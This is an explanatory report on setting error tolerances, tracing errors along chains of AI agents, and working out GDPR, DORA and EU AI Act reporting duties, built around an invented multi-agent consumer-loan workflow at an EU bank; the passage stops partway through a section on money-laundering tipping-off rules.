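# Failure detection, escalation and conflict resolution among different AI agents in shared workflows

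## What a mixed workflow of AI agents is, and what can fail in it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again until it has finished the task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a fixed script that calls a language model at one point does not count as one. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that authorises its work and is accountable for what it does.

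Organisations split a long job into a chain or network of tasks for several agents. The workflow is mixed if those agents differ in model, owner, required accuracy or legal duties. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the tasks and collects the results. In a handoff, one agent passes work or information to another. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) points out that each handoff makes the later result depend on the earlier one, because the first agent's output becomes the second agent's input.

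Banks already run many agents but may link few of them into chains. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites BNY's report that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an in-house platform, and describes agents at DBS that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 staff. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* lists JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard among the firms deploying multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Firms that did connect agents in customer-facing work usually arranged them in stages, with one agent active at a time. Reid and colleagues and *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* may differ mainly in what they count as a multi-agent system.

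### Errors, failures and incidents

An error is a wrong output or action by one agent. A failure occurs when a step or a whole workflow does not deliver what it must. An incident is a failure that a law, a regulator or a contract requires someone to record or report.

The first two terms differ slightly from standard usage in computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or supposed cause of an error. It also treats every component as a system itself, so the right word depends on where one draws the boundary. When an agent misreads a payslip, its own service has failed in this sense, but for the loan process around it the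 wrong figure is only an error. Reserving "error" for the single agent distinguishes these levels. It also allows for a tolerance, the highest error rate that a step may have, because a step can contain some errors and still deliver what it must.

Many errors never become failures, as Avižienis and colleagues stress. A person may catch the wrong figure, or no later step may use it.

Failures can also occur when no agent has made an error. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but their total of €1,600 exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid for a trip that will not happen.

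A second case comes from lending. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider agents that score applicants cautiously, by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

Two loan applicants have the same estimate of 70, with a caution factor of 1 and an approval threshold of 65 (all invented numbers). The first has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 3, so she scores 67 and gets the loan. The second has little credit history and an uncertainty of 8, so he scores 62 and is refused. Each agent passes its own check that applicants with equal cautious scores receive equal decisions. Across the whole portfolio, however, people with little credit history get fewer loans than equally creditworthy people with long histories, and the bank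 may have broken a limit on unequal approval rates. The authors, who work at Santander's AI laboratory, offer this as a proof that such cases can exist. They support it with simulations but no measurements from a real bank. The proof is enough to show that checking each agent separately cannot guarantee the result of the whole workflow. Such cases can also count as failures under the definition by Avižienis and colleagues, which includes services whose specification did not properly describe what the system was for.

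Whether a failure is an incident depends on rules outside the workflow. Suppose an agent misreads an applicant's date of birth. One wrong field in several hundred may be acceptable at the document-reading step, but the same wrong date could lead a money-laundering check to clear the wrong person, and the bank might then have to report what happened. A single standard for handling errors is hard to write mainly because it is difficult to tell, at the step where an error occurs, how serious it will be at the next.

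### Four ways in which agents differ

Agents differ first in their models and tools. Two agents on different models tend to make different mistakes, so each is useful for checking the other, while agents that share a base model are prone to miss the same things. An agent's tools determine what its errors can affect. Hsu and colleagues note that the same product poses a different risk with read-only access to test data than with live credentials. They add that the risk changes whenever the supplier updates the model, or the deployer adds a tool or widens the agent's access. An agent that stayed within safe limits in March may exceed them in June, even though nobody decided to change the limits. Anyone who receives its work therefore needs to know which version produced it.

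Who owns the agents makes a bigger difference. An organisation that owns all the agents can read every log and give every agent the same goal. Agents with different owners hold private documents and instructions, and their principals' interests may diverge. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents for different principals had to complete a task together, and sorted what went wrong into 20 kinds of failure. Agents never went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the protocol forced them to. In one run, an agent listed an expert report as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that held it. The scenarios were artificial and automated tools did much of the sorting, so the study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

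Even honest agents with different owners can misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues point out that a field named "deadline" or "authorised" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver, even when both use the same form. Neither agent sees anything wrong, and each owner's records show a correct message.

Steps also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Mistakes that are acceptable from an agent that sorts incoming mail are unacceptable from one that moves money. Problems arise when a more tolerant step hands work to a stricter one, because the stricter agent receives input of lower quality than its owner would have accepted. Somebody then has to add a check between the two steps or make the first one stricter, though the first step's owner may see no reason to take on that burden.

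Finally, agents fall under different legal duties. Credit scoring counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that a firm's obligations under the Act depend on whether it provides the system or uses it. Two firms can therefore face different duties over the same error, and the firm that notices it first may not be the one that has to report it. A duty may even prevent an explanation. In an example from Shekkizhar and colleagues, outside lawyers cannot pass privileged documents to another firm, even if those documents would clear things up.

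### A consumer loan at an EU bank

An imaginary bank in the EU uses agents to handle consumer loans. All figures in this example are invented. An applicant asks for €15,000, and their personal agent sends the bank payslips and account statements. The bank's document-reading agent turns these into structured fields such as employer, monthly income and existing debts. A credit-scoring agent checks that the fields are complete, runs the bank's statistical scoring model as a tool and recommends approval or refusal. An outside vendor's agent screens the applicant for signs of money laundering. If both results are favourable, a payment agent transfers the money, and a customer-letter agent writes to the applicant with the decision. An ordinary program at the bank acts as orchestrator.

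Most parts of this chain have counterparts in the literature. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists document intake, extraction from pay stubs and bank statements, and customer communications among lending uses. Hsu and colleagues describe a loan-origination agent that pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for a person's approval before it writes to any system. Mortgage firms have begun to use such agents. But baseline models had weak accuracy on *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests in which a model checks a mortgage applicant's claims against documents such as bank statements. Failures could therefore plausibly start at the document-reading step.

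| Agent | Owner | Task | Worst plausible error | Can the error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's agent | Applicant | Supplies documents and answers questions | Sends a false document, or private data that the bank did not need | A new document can replace a false one before the decision; nobody can recall data already sent |
| Document-reading agent | Bank | Turns documents into structured fields | Reads a monthly income of €2,400 as €4,200 | Yes, until another agent acts on the figure |
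| Credit-scoring agent | Bank | Runs the scoring model and recommends a decision | Recommends a loan that the applicant cannot repay, or refuses a sound applicant | Easily before the bank announces the decision, only partly afterwards |
| Screening agent | Outside vendor | Checks for signs of money laundering | Clears a person whom the bank should have stopped | The vendor can withdraw the clearance, but that does not bring back money already paid out |
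| Payment agent | Bank | Transfers the loan | Pays twice, or pays the wrong account | Only if the bank can recover the money from whoever received it |
| Customer-letter agent | Bank | Tells the applicant the decision and the reasons | Announces an approval before the checks have finished | No; a correction can follow, but the applicant may already have acted |

The last column matters because software developers are used to restoring an earlier state when something breaks, and effects on the outside world generally can't be reversed that way. Trofimov and Novikov explain that such effects call for compensation, a later action that cancels the effect of a completed step. Their examples closely resemble the loan case. A payment goes through but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent pays again. An offer letter goes out before approval is complete, and approval then fails. A company withdraws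 an offer after a supplier has acted on it, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did. In the loan case, an applicant who reads a premature approval may sign for a car the same afternoon.

An error can thus become much more serious from one handoff to the next. Correcting the misread income takes a moment while it is only a field in a form. Once the payment agent has sent €15,000 based on that figure, the borrower may be unable to repay the bank.

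### Three levels of shared governance

How much the bank can do about an error also depends on whose agent made it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum common rules that interacting agents must follow.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, controls the systems they run on, and can change or stop any of them without asking anyone. The bank's document-reading, credit-scoring, payment and customer-letter agents are governed this way. If the payment agent keeps receiving bad figures, the bank can suspend it, read the logs of all four agents and require a stricter format for handoffs.

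In federated governance, several organisations share agreed rules and common infrastructure, such as message formats and identity checks, but each governs only its own agents. Their agreement may also deal with liability and disputes. The link between the bank and the vendor's screening agent is federated in this example because the vendor sets its own screening rules, updates its model on its own schedule and keeps its own logs. The bank can demand little beyond what the contract provides for. A different contract could move the link up a level. Reid and colleagues treat an agent that a supplier runs under the organisation's authority as one agent that the two deploy jointly, and so as compatible with singular governance. The classification depends on who has authority over the agent, which may not be the organisation that hosts it.

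Open environments have no common authority. The applicant's agent is hard to classify, since the bank probably knows who the applicant is. Reid and colleagues place trusted customers who have accepted a firm's terms under federated governance, but the open category includes customers the firm cannot rely on to keep those terms. One of their examples of an open environment is an agent that processes outside documents, which another agent may have written. A first-time applicant with an unknown agent fits that description. The bank cannot inspect, correct or switch off this agent, so the safest course is to treat whatever it sends as unverified. The bank can also limit any damage by giving its own document-reading agent few tools and a narrow task.

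A single loan therefore crosses all three levels. Under the test of minimum common rules, the workflow as a whole belongs to the open category, even though four of its six agents are inside one bank. Reid and colleagues warn against this kind of misclassification, in which a firm designs a service for human customers, classes it as fully under its own control, and overlooks the agent that a customer has connected to it.

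The misread income illustrates the tasks involved, roughly in the order the bank meets them. Before any application arrives, the bank has to set requirements for how accurate each agent must be and identify which failures the law obliges it to report. Once the agents are running, a person or system must detect that €4,200 is wrong and tell the agents that have used the figure. Escalation passes the problem to an agent or person with more authority, information or skill. If the applicant's agent and the document-reading agent stand by different incomes, the bank needs an arbiter with the authority to resolve the conflict. The bank must then stop the error from spreading and undo what it can. It also has to trace which agent and step caused the failure and which principal answers for it, which is called attribution. Finally, it has to test whether these arrangements work, preferably before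 real money depends on them.

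## Setting how accurate each agent must be

The bank in the loan example needs an error tolerance for every step. It can set each one by considering how much harm an error would do, how much of that harm could be reversed, and how likely someone is to correct the error in time. A step's tolerance therefore depends on the rest of the workflow. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues more generally that when a model is one component of a larger system, its required reliability has to follow from what the whole system must deliver, given the safeguards and means of recovery around the model.

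### From the harm of an error to a tolerance

Suppose the bank accepts an average loss of €2 per application from errors at any one step. This figure, like all those for the loan, is invented. Two formulas then give the tolerance:

average cost of an error = (chance of correction × cost of correcting) + (chance of no correction × lasting harm)

tolerance = accepted loss per application ÷ average cost of an error

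Lasting harm is what remains after the bank has undone whatever it can, so an irreversible step has a high figure here.

| Step | Chance of correction | Cost of correcting | Lasting harm | Average cost of an error | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reading | 90% | €5 | €1,000 | €104.50 | 1.9% |
| Payment | 60% | €100 | €15,000 | €6,060 | 0.033% |

The document-reading agent is allowed an error in about one in 52 applications, and the payment agent in about one in 3,000. A document-reading agent that gets 99% of applications right is therefore accurate enough. A payment agent that gets 99.9% right makes a tenth as many errors, but that is still about three times as many as it is allowed.

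These tolerances change when other parts of the workflow change. If the bank drops a staff review that used to catch misread figures, the chance that an error made at the document-reading step is corrected might fall from 90% to 50%. An error there would then cost €502.50 on average, and the tolerance would shrink to 0.4%. The agent would now be too inaccurate, even though its error rate had not changed.

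The tolerated error rate also depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a screening error costs the bank €500 on average, but the contract makes the vendor pay only €40 of that. With the same accepted loss of €2, the vendor correctly calculates a tolerance of 5%, and the bank correctly calculates 0.4%. The bank has to write its own figure into the contract, because the vendor has no reason to choose it.

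Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. A misspelled employer's name costs the bank almost nothing, but a wrong date of birth can be expensive if it makes the money-laundering check return the wrong result. The bank therefore needs separate tolerances for different kinds of error at the same step. If the law forbids an outcome, the bank can't weigh it against €2 per application.

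### How errors add up along the chain

Assume that the document-reading agent gets 99% of applications right, the credit-scoring agent 97%, the screening agent 95%, the payment agent 99.9% and the customer-letter agent 98%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five steps succeed is

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.98 = 0.893

About 107 of every 1,000 applications therefore contain at least one error, although no agent fails on more than 50. A check that catches and repairs 80% of the screening agent's errors would raise that step's success rate from 95% to 99% (0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) and the whole chain's to 93.1%.

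The same check would raise the overall success rate less elsewhere, to 91.5% at the scoring step and only 89.4% at the payment step. But the success rate counts a clumsy letter and a lost €15,000 as one failure each. Payment errors cost the bank an average of €6.06 per application (0.1% of €6,060), so a check that prevented 80% of them would save about €4.85 per application. The bank needs to calculate both the success rate and the money saved to decide where to put a check.

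Checks can also spoil correct work. If the check on the screening agent turned 1% of its correct results into wrong ones, the chain would succeed 92.2% of the time instead of 93.1%. If it spoiled more than 4.2% of them, the check would cause more errors than it repaired.

The bank can also work backwards from a target. For 99% of applications to go through without an error, five equally accurate steps would each have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. When error rates are this low, they roughly add up, so the bank can treat the target as a 1% error allowance and divide it among the steps. It makes sense to give most of it to the steps where errors do the least harm.

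### When errors are correlated

Real errors often share a cause. For example, a blurred scan may lead to a wrong income, a wrong score and a wrong letter. This can raise the share of applications without any error, because the errors fall on fewer applications. With the accuracies above, the share could be as high as 95% if errors coincide as much as possible, or as low as 88.9% if they never do.

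Correlated errors also make checks less effective. A checking agent that tends to miss the same errors as the first agent may repair only 40% of the errors instead of 80%, and the chain would then succeed 91.2% of the time. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The bank should therefore measure how well a check works on errors that the first agent really makes.

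An early error can also cause later ones. In experiments in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error planted in the first agent's instructions spread to the later agents in a chain one after another. The later errors don't lower the success rate further, since the application has already failed, but they leave the bank with more to undo.

Errors in shared information are particularly damaging. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow that answered questions based on Wikipedia. When the error was in the input that all agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in only one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows when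 the shared input contained an error. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models working together reach near-total consensus and correct hardly any errors.

Yu and colleagues' agents shared a base model and often failed even without planted errors, so a bank should not expect the same numbers. The contrast still matters for the loan because the scoring, screening and letter agents may all use the fields from the document-reading step, and an error there resembles the shared kind. The bank should count these knock-on effects as part of the lasting harm of a misread field.

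### Why accuracy figures cannot simply be compared

The multiplication above treats five percentages as the same kind of number. In practice, each would come from a different sort of test.

When an agent reads a payslip, a person can check its answers against the document. Its measured accuracy still depends on whether we count fields or whole applications. If the agent reads 99% of fields correctly, errors are independent, and each application has 20 fields, only 82% of applications will have every field correct.

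A credit score can't be checked against a correct answer on the day the agent produces it. If a borrower with an estimated 5% risk of default fails to repay, the estimate may still have been sound. Testing it requires later repayment data from many borrowers, and applicants the bank refused never supply any. For the scoring step, the 97% in the multiplication must therefore measure something else, such as how often the agent runs the right model on the right fields and passes on the result unchanged.

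Stricter screening misses fewer money launderers but raises more false alarms. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. If one applicant in 1,000 is laundering money, an agent that clears everybody is 99.9% accurate but misses every launderer. The bank therefore needs a separate tolerance for each kind of error.

A program can check the amount and the decision in the customer letter, but a reader has to judge whether the explanation is clear. Zhao points out that what counts as an acceptable tone in an email may depend partly on the user, and that the people or models who judge such results also make mistakes. An accuracy figure of 98% could therefore depend as much on the judge as on the agent.

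Even two error rates for the same task may not be comparable, because they depend on the mix of cases. Suppose the document-reading agent makes errors in 0.5% of applications with digital documents and 5.5% of those with phone photos. If one application in ten comes with photos, the overall error rate is 1%. If a new advertising campaign raises this share to four in ten, the rate rises to 2.5%, above the tolerance of 1.9%. For this reason, Zhao argues that nobody can state a model's reliability without saying who uses it and under what conditions. Public benchmarks are poor substitutes for testing on the workflow's own cases, since the designers of many benchmarks deliberately favour difficult cases.

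The bank can compare the steps by converting each figure into expected loss per application, with a separate cost for each kind of error. The conversion is rough, but it expresses the losses from a missed money launderer and an unclear letter in the same unit.

### Experiments on errors that pass downstream

An early step can be allowed more errors if later agents repair many of them. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured such repairs in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task after seeing that answer, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and exam subjects, and compared every agent's answer with the correct one.

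The planner's accuracy mattered most. As the planner, GPT-4o answered 40.5% of exam questions incorrectly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.4%. The executors and critics corrected 1.3% to 10% of wrong answers, depending on the model and role, but also turned 0.25% to 1.9% of correct answers into wrong ones.

Barrak's results suggest that the share of earlier errors that later agents repair varies greatly with the task. When GPT-4o was the planner, 213 of its 526 answers to exam questions were wrong, but only about 84 of the final answers were, so later agents must have repaired at least 129 errors, or 61%. On logic questions, the same calculation gives at least 26 of 162, or 16%. Reid and colleagues cite the study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, but the exam figures do not fit that reading. The study's published repair rates are probably shares of all cases,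 including those with nothing to repair. A bank would therefore have to measure repair on its own documents.

Better handoffs helped on some tasks. Barrak compared a plain chain of agents with one that had defined roles, structured handoffs and a record of each agent's answer. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61% to 98%, but accuracy on logic questions stayed at about 80%. Gemini alone scored 99% on the programming questions, so a better model could have achieved the same result. The questions were also multiple-choice, which makes them much easier to mark than most office work.

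Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied how errors grow under different ways of organising agents. They tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. They compared four team designs with a single agent, and gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

| Design | How the agents work together | Reported error amplification | Average success rate |
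|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a last step joins their outputs unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work and checks results | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct exchange between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

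The amplification figure of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues give a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger figure does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent. The single agents failed at 53% of the tasks, so no design could have failed even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also offers a theorem that, under simple assumptions, independent agents can multiply the failure rate by at most their number, which was three in Kim and colleagues' standard set-up.

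Once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. In tests of three newer models on the web-research tasks, independent agents did worse than a single agent when they used GPT-5.2, but slightly better when they used either of two Gemini 3.0 models. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a bank's error rate by 17.2 or 4.4.

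In the same study, designs in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. If the check on the bank's screening agent removed 22.7% of errors instead of 80%, the loan chain would succeed 90.4% of the time rather than 93.1%. This is only a rough guide, because the teams in the study worked together on one task, unlike the specialised agents in a loan chain. But it suggests a bank should not assume an 80% repair rate before measuring its own.

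### Safety integrity levels and language-model agents

Engineers have long set graded reliability targets for equipment that protects people. Under IEC 61508, an international standard used in the process industry, a safety function such as an automatic shutdown receives a safety integrity level. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that these levels set the target probability of failure and the required rigour of development according to the consequences of a dangerous failure. The bank's tolerances likewise depend on the consequences of failure.

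The target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function cannot do its job when needed. Zhao describes a simple way to estimate it. Testers draw cases in the proportions expected in real use, run the system on each, judge every result against the specification and count the dangerous failures. The share of cases that fail dangerously is a sound estimate if the cases are independent, the judging is accurate and the system doesn't change.

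Language-model agents make all these conditions harder to meet. The mix of cases changes with the customers, as with the phone photos. Some outputs have no exact specification. If an agent carries over a conversation or memory from one case to the next, its results are not independent, and Zhao warns that 2,000 such observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Rewording a task without changing it can alter the agent's behaviour, and an update by the supplier can make earlier tests irrelevant. Confirming that the payment agent makes no more than one error in 3,000 would take many thousands of test payments, and the model might change before the bank had finished.

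*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that developers of conventional software usually meet a higher level by following more rigorous methods, instead of measuring random failures as they would with hardware. These methods offer less assurance for a learned model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Careful development of the payment agent would therefore not show that it pays the right account.

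The standard does offer a useful way to divide the work. A safety function reduces the danger from the system it protects, and the bank can apply its strictest target to a similar safeguard around the agent. An ordinary program could block any transfer to an account other than the one on the approved application, and any second payment of the same loan. These rules are exact enough for conventional testing. If the program stopped 80% of the payment agent's errors, the remaining error rate would be 0.02%, within the tolerance of 0.033%. The program could not stop a payment to an account number that was already wrong on the application, so the bank would have to verify that number earlier.

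## Working out which legal duties apply to a failure

Whether a failure legally counts as an incident depends little on the tolerances the bank has calculated. The bank may not have to notify any authority when an agent makes twice as many errors as its tolerance allows, but a single misdirected file can start a 72-hour deadline. Several laws may also apply to one event, each with its own trigger, deadline and recipient.

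### A faulty screening agent

In this invented example, a faulty update stops the vendor's screening agent from returning results one Monday. Loan payments, which need the agent's clearance, stop at 08:00, and bank staff notice at 08:30. At 11:00 the vendor tells the bank that the update also showed 3,000 applicants' files to another bank that uses the agent. Payments resume at 13:00.

Exposing the files was a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The risk is lower if the other bank can be trusted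 to delete the files. But they contain identity documents and screening results for 3,000 people, so the controller would be wise to notify.

The vendor is a processor, which means it handles the data on the bank's behalf. It must tell the bank without undue delay, and the bank counts as aware once the vendor has told it. The 72 hours therefore end at 11:00 on Thursday. If the vendor also used the files for its own purposes, such as pooling data across its clients, it would be a controller for that use and might have to notify the authority itself. Under Article 34, the bank must also inform the applicants if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

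The blocked payments fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU banks since January 2025. DORA requires a bank to report major incidents in its information systems, even if a supplier caused them. To be major, an incident must affect critical services and either involve a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or cross at least two of several thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports an important function, costs above €100,000, effects in two or more member states, and a loss of data that impairs the bank's business or its compliance with the law. Monday's fault probably crosses the downtime and data-loss thresholds, if the bank classes loan payments as an important function.

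Incidents with the same apparent cause that happen at least twice within six months also count as one major incident if together they meet the test. An agent that keeps repeating a minor mistake could therefore create a reportable incident even though no single occurrence was serious.

The bank must send its first DORA notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it classifies Monday's fault at 13:00, the notification is due at 17:00 that day. A second report is due 72 hours after the first, which is 17:00 on Thursday if the bank sends the first at its deadline. That is six hours after the GDPR deadline, and the report goes to a different authority.

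| Law | Trigger | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The controller; a processor must tell the controller | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
| DORA, Article 19 | A major incident in information systems | The bank | First notification: 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness. Second report: 72 hours later. Final report: one month after the second | National financial supervisor, which forwards reports from the largest banks to the European Central Bank |
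| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority, usually the financial supervisor for a bank's own system |

Even once all its rules apply, the AI Act would not require a third report about Monday's failure, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that only screen for money laundering. This might change if the bank used the screening result in the credit score.

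### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR and DORA duties are fully in force, but most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

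The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on serious incidents, gives August 2026 as its start date. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Together, these provisions suggest that Article 73 does not cover the bank's scoring agent in December 2026, though a regulator or court could read them differently.

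Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty is separate from a bank's own, and a bank should not expect a model maker's report to replace its own. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

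GDPR deadlines may change under a proposed reform of data protection and incident reporting. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the reform in October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council wants organisations to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and to have 96 hours to do so. In the example, the deadline would move to 11:00 on Friday, and the duty might no longer apply. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted in late November that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position.

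There is also no single reporting portal yet. Slides in a working paper of the Council of the EU describe the original plan for one EU portal to take reports under the GDPR, DORA and three other laws. The slides do not list the AI Act, so the bank might still have had to report a discriminatory credit score elsewhere. The Council now prefers a national entry point in each member state. Even with a single portal, the bank would have to work out which law applies, because the legal tests would still differ.

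### Logging, human oversight and accuracy under the AI Act

From December 2027, four articles of the AI Act will matter most for errors in a high-risk system. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

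Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. The article sets no percentage, so the bank has to work out its own tolerance. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A scoring agent that accepts a monthly income of €4,200 without comparing it with the applicant's account statements might fail to meet this requirement, even though another agent misread the figure.

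Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though the Act does not limit how many cases one person may oversee. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it identifies a serious incident in a system it bought, it must tell the provider immediately.

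| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring agent | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| Document-reading agent | Probably not on its own | Turning documents into structured fields is a narrow procedural task |
| Screening agent | No, unless its result feeds into the credit score | Annex III does not list money-laundering checks by banks |
| Payment agent | No | It carries out a decision already made |
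| Customer-letter agent | No, if it only reports the decision and reasons | It does not assess the applicant |
| Applicant's agent | No | It does not assess creditworthiness for a lender, and personal use creates no deployer duties |

The four articles therefore clearly apply to only one of the six agents. The document-reading agent's classification depends on where the provider draws the system's boundary. If the bank puts the document reader and the scoring agent into service as one credit-scoring system, the duties cover both. Otherwise the Act requires logs of the score but not of the misreading that made it wrong. DORA's general logging rules fill part of this gap for the bank's own agents. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

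The bank also needs to know whether it is the provider. It is the provider if it developed the scoring agent and put it into service under its own name. It also becomes the provider if it adapts a general-purpose agent to score credit. In that case, the European Union now requires the original supplier to tell the bank about known limitations and ways the system fails, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

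Who receives a report also depends on the provider. A bank reports serious incidents in its own scoring system to its financial supervisor. An AI company that sold the bank a finished scoring system built on the company's own model would report to the AI Office.

For a bank, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, as a bank arguably does under DORA, Article 73 requires it to report only such breaches. The cautious scoring agents described earlier each pass their own checks but together refuse too many people with little credit history. If this pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination, the bank may have to report it within 15 days, even though no agent made an error and no system stopped working.

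### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

Logs help the bank reconstruct a failure, but they can contain a lot of personal data. A complete log of the document-reading agent's work would include every payslip and account statement. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have their data erased.

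The GDPR settles much of this conflict. The right to erasure does not apply to data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation, or to bring or defend a legal claim. From December 2027, the bank could therefore refuse to delete the scoring agent's required logs after two months. But the exception covers only what the obligation requires. A record of the document, the agent's version and the income it extracted may be enough to trace an error. The bank would find it much harder to justify keeping a second copy of the whole account statement.

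In December 2026, the bank cannot yet cite the AI Act as its reason for keeping logs, so it has to rely on other duties, each of which covers different data. For example, EU money-laundering law requires banks to keep records of customer checks and transactions for five years after the relationship ends, and then generally to delete the personal data. The bank may therefore need to split a single agent's log into parts with different deletion dates.

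Data may still be personal after names are replaced with codes. Lewis Silkin explains that, under a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, coded data may be personal data for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Processors do not count as independent recipients, so a vendor that screens applicants on the bank's behalf would still hold personal data even if its logs contained only codes.

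### Explaining a refusal without revealing a suspicion

Suppose the screening agent flags an applicant, and the bank reports its suspicion to the financial intelligence unit, the national authority that receives such reports. EU money-laundering law forbids the bank from telling the applicant that it has made the report, or even that it is analysing a possible case of money laundering.

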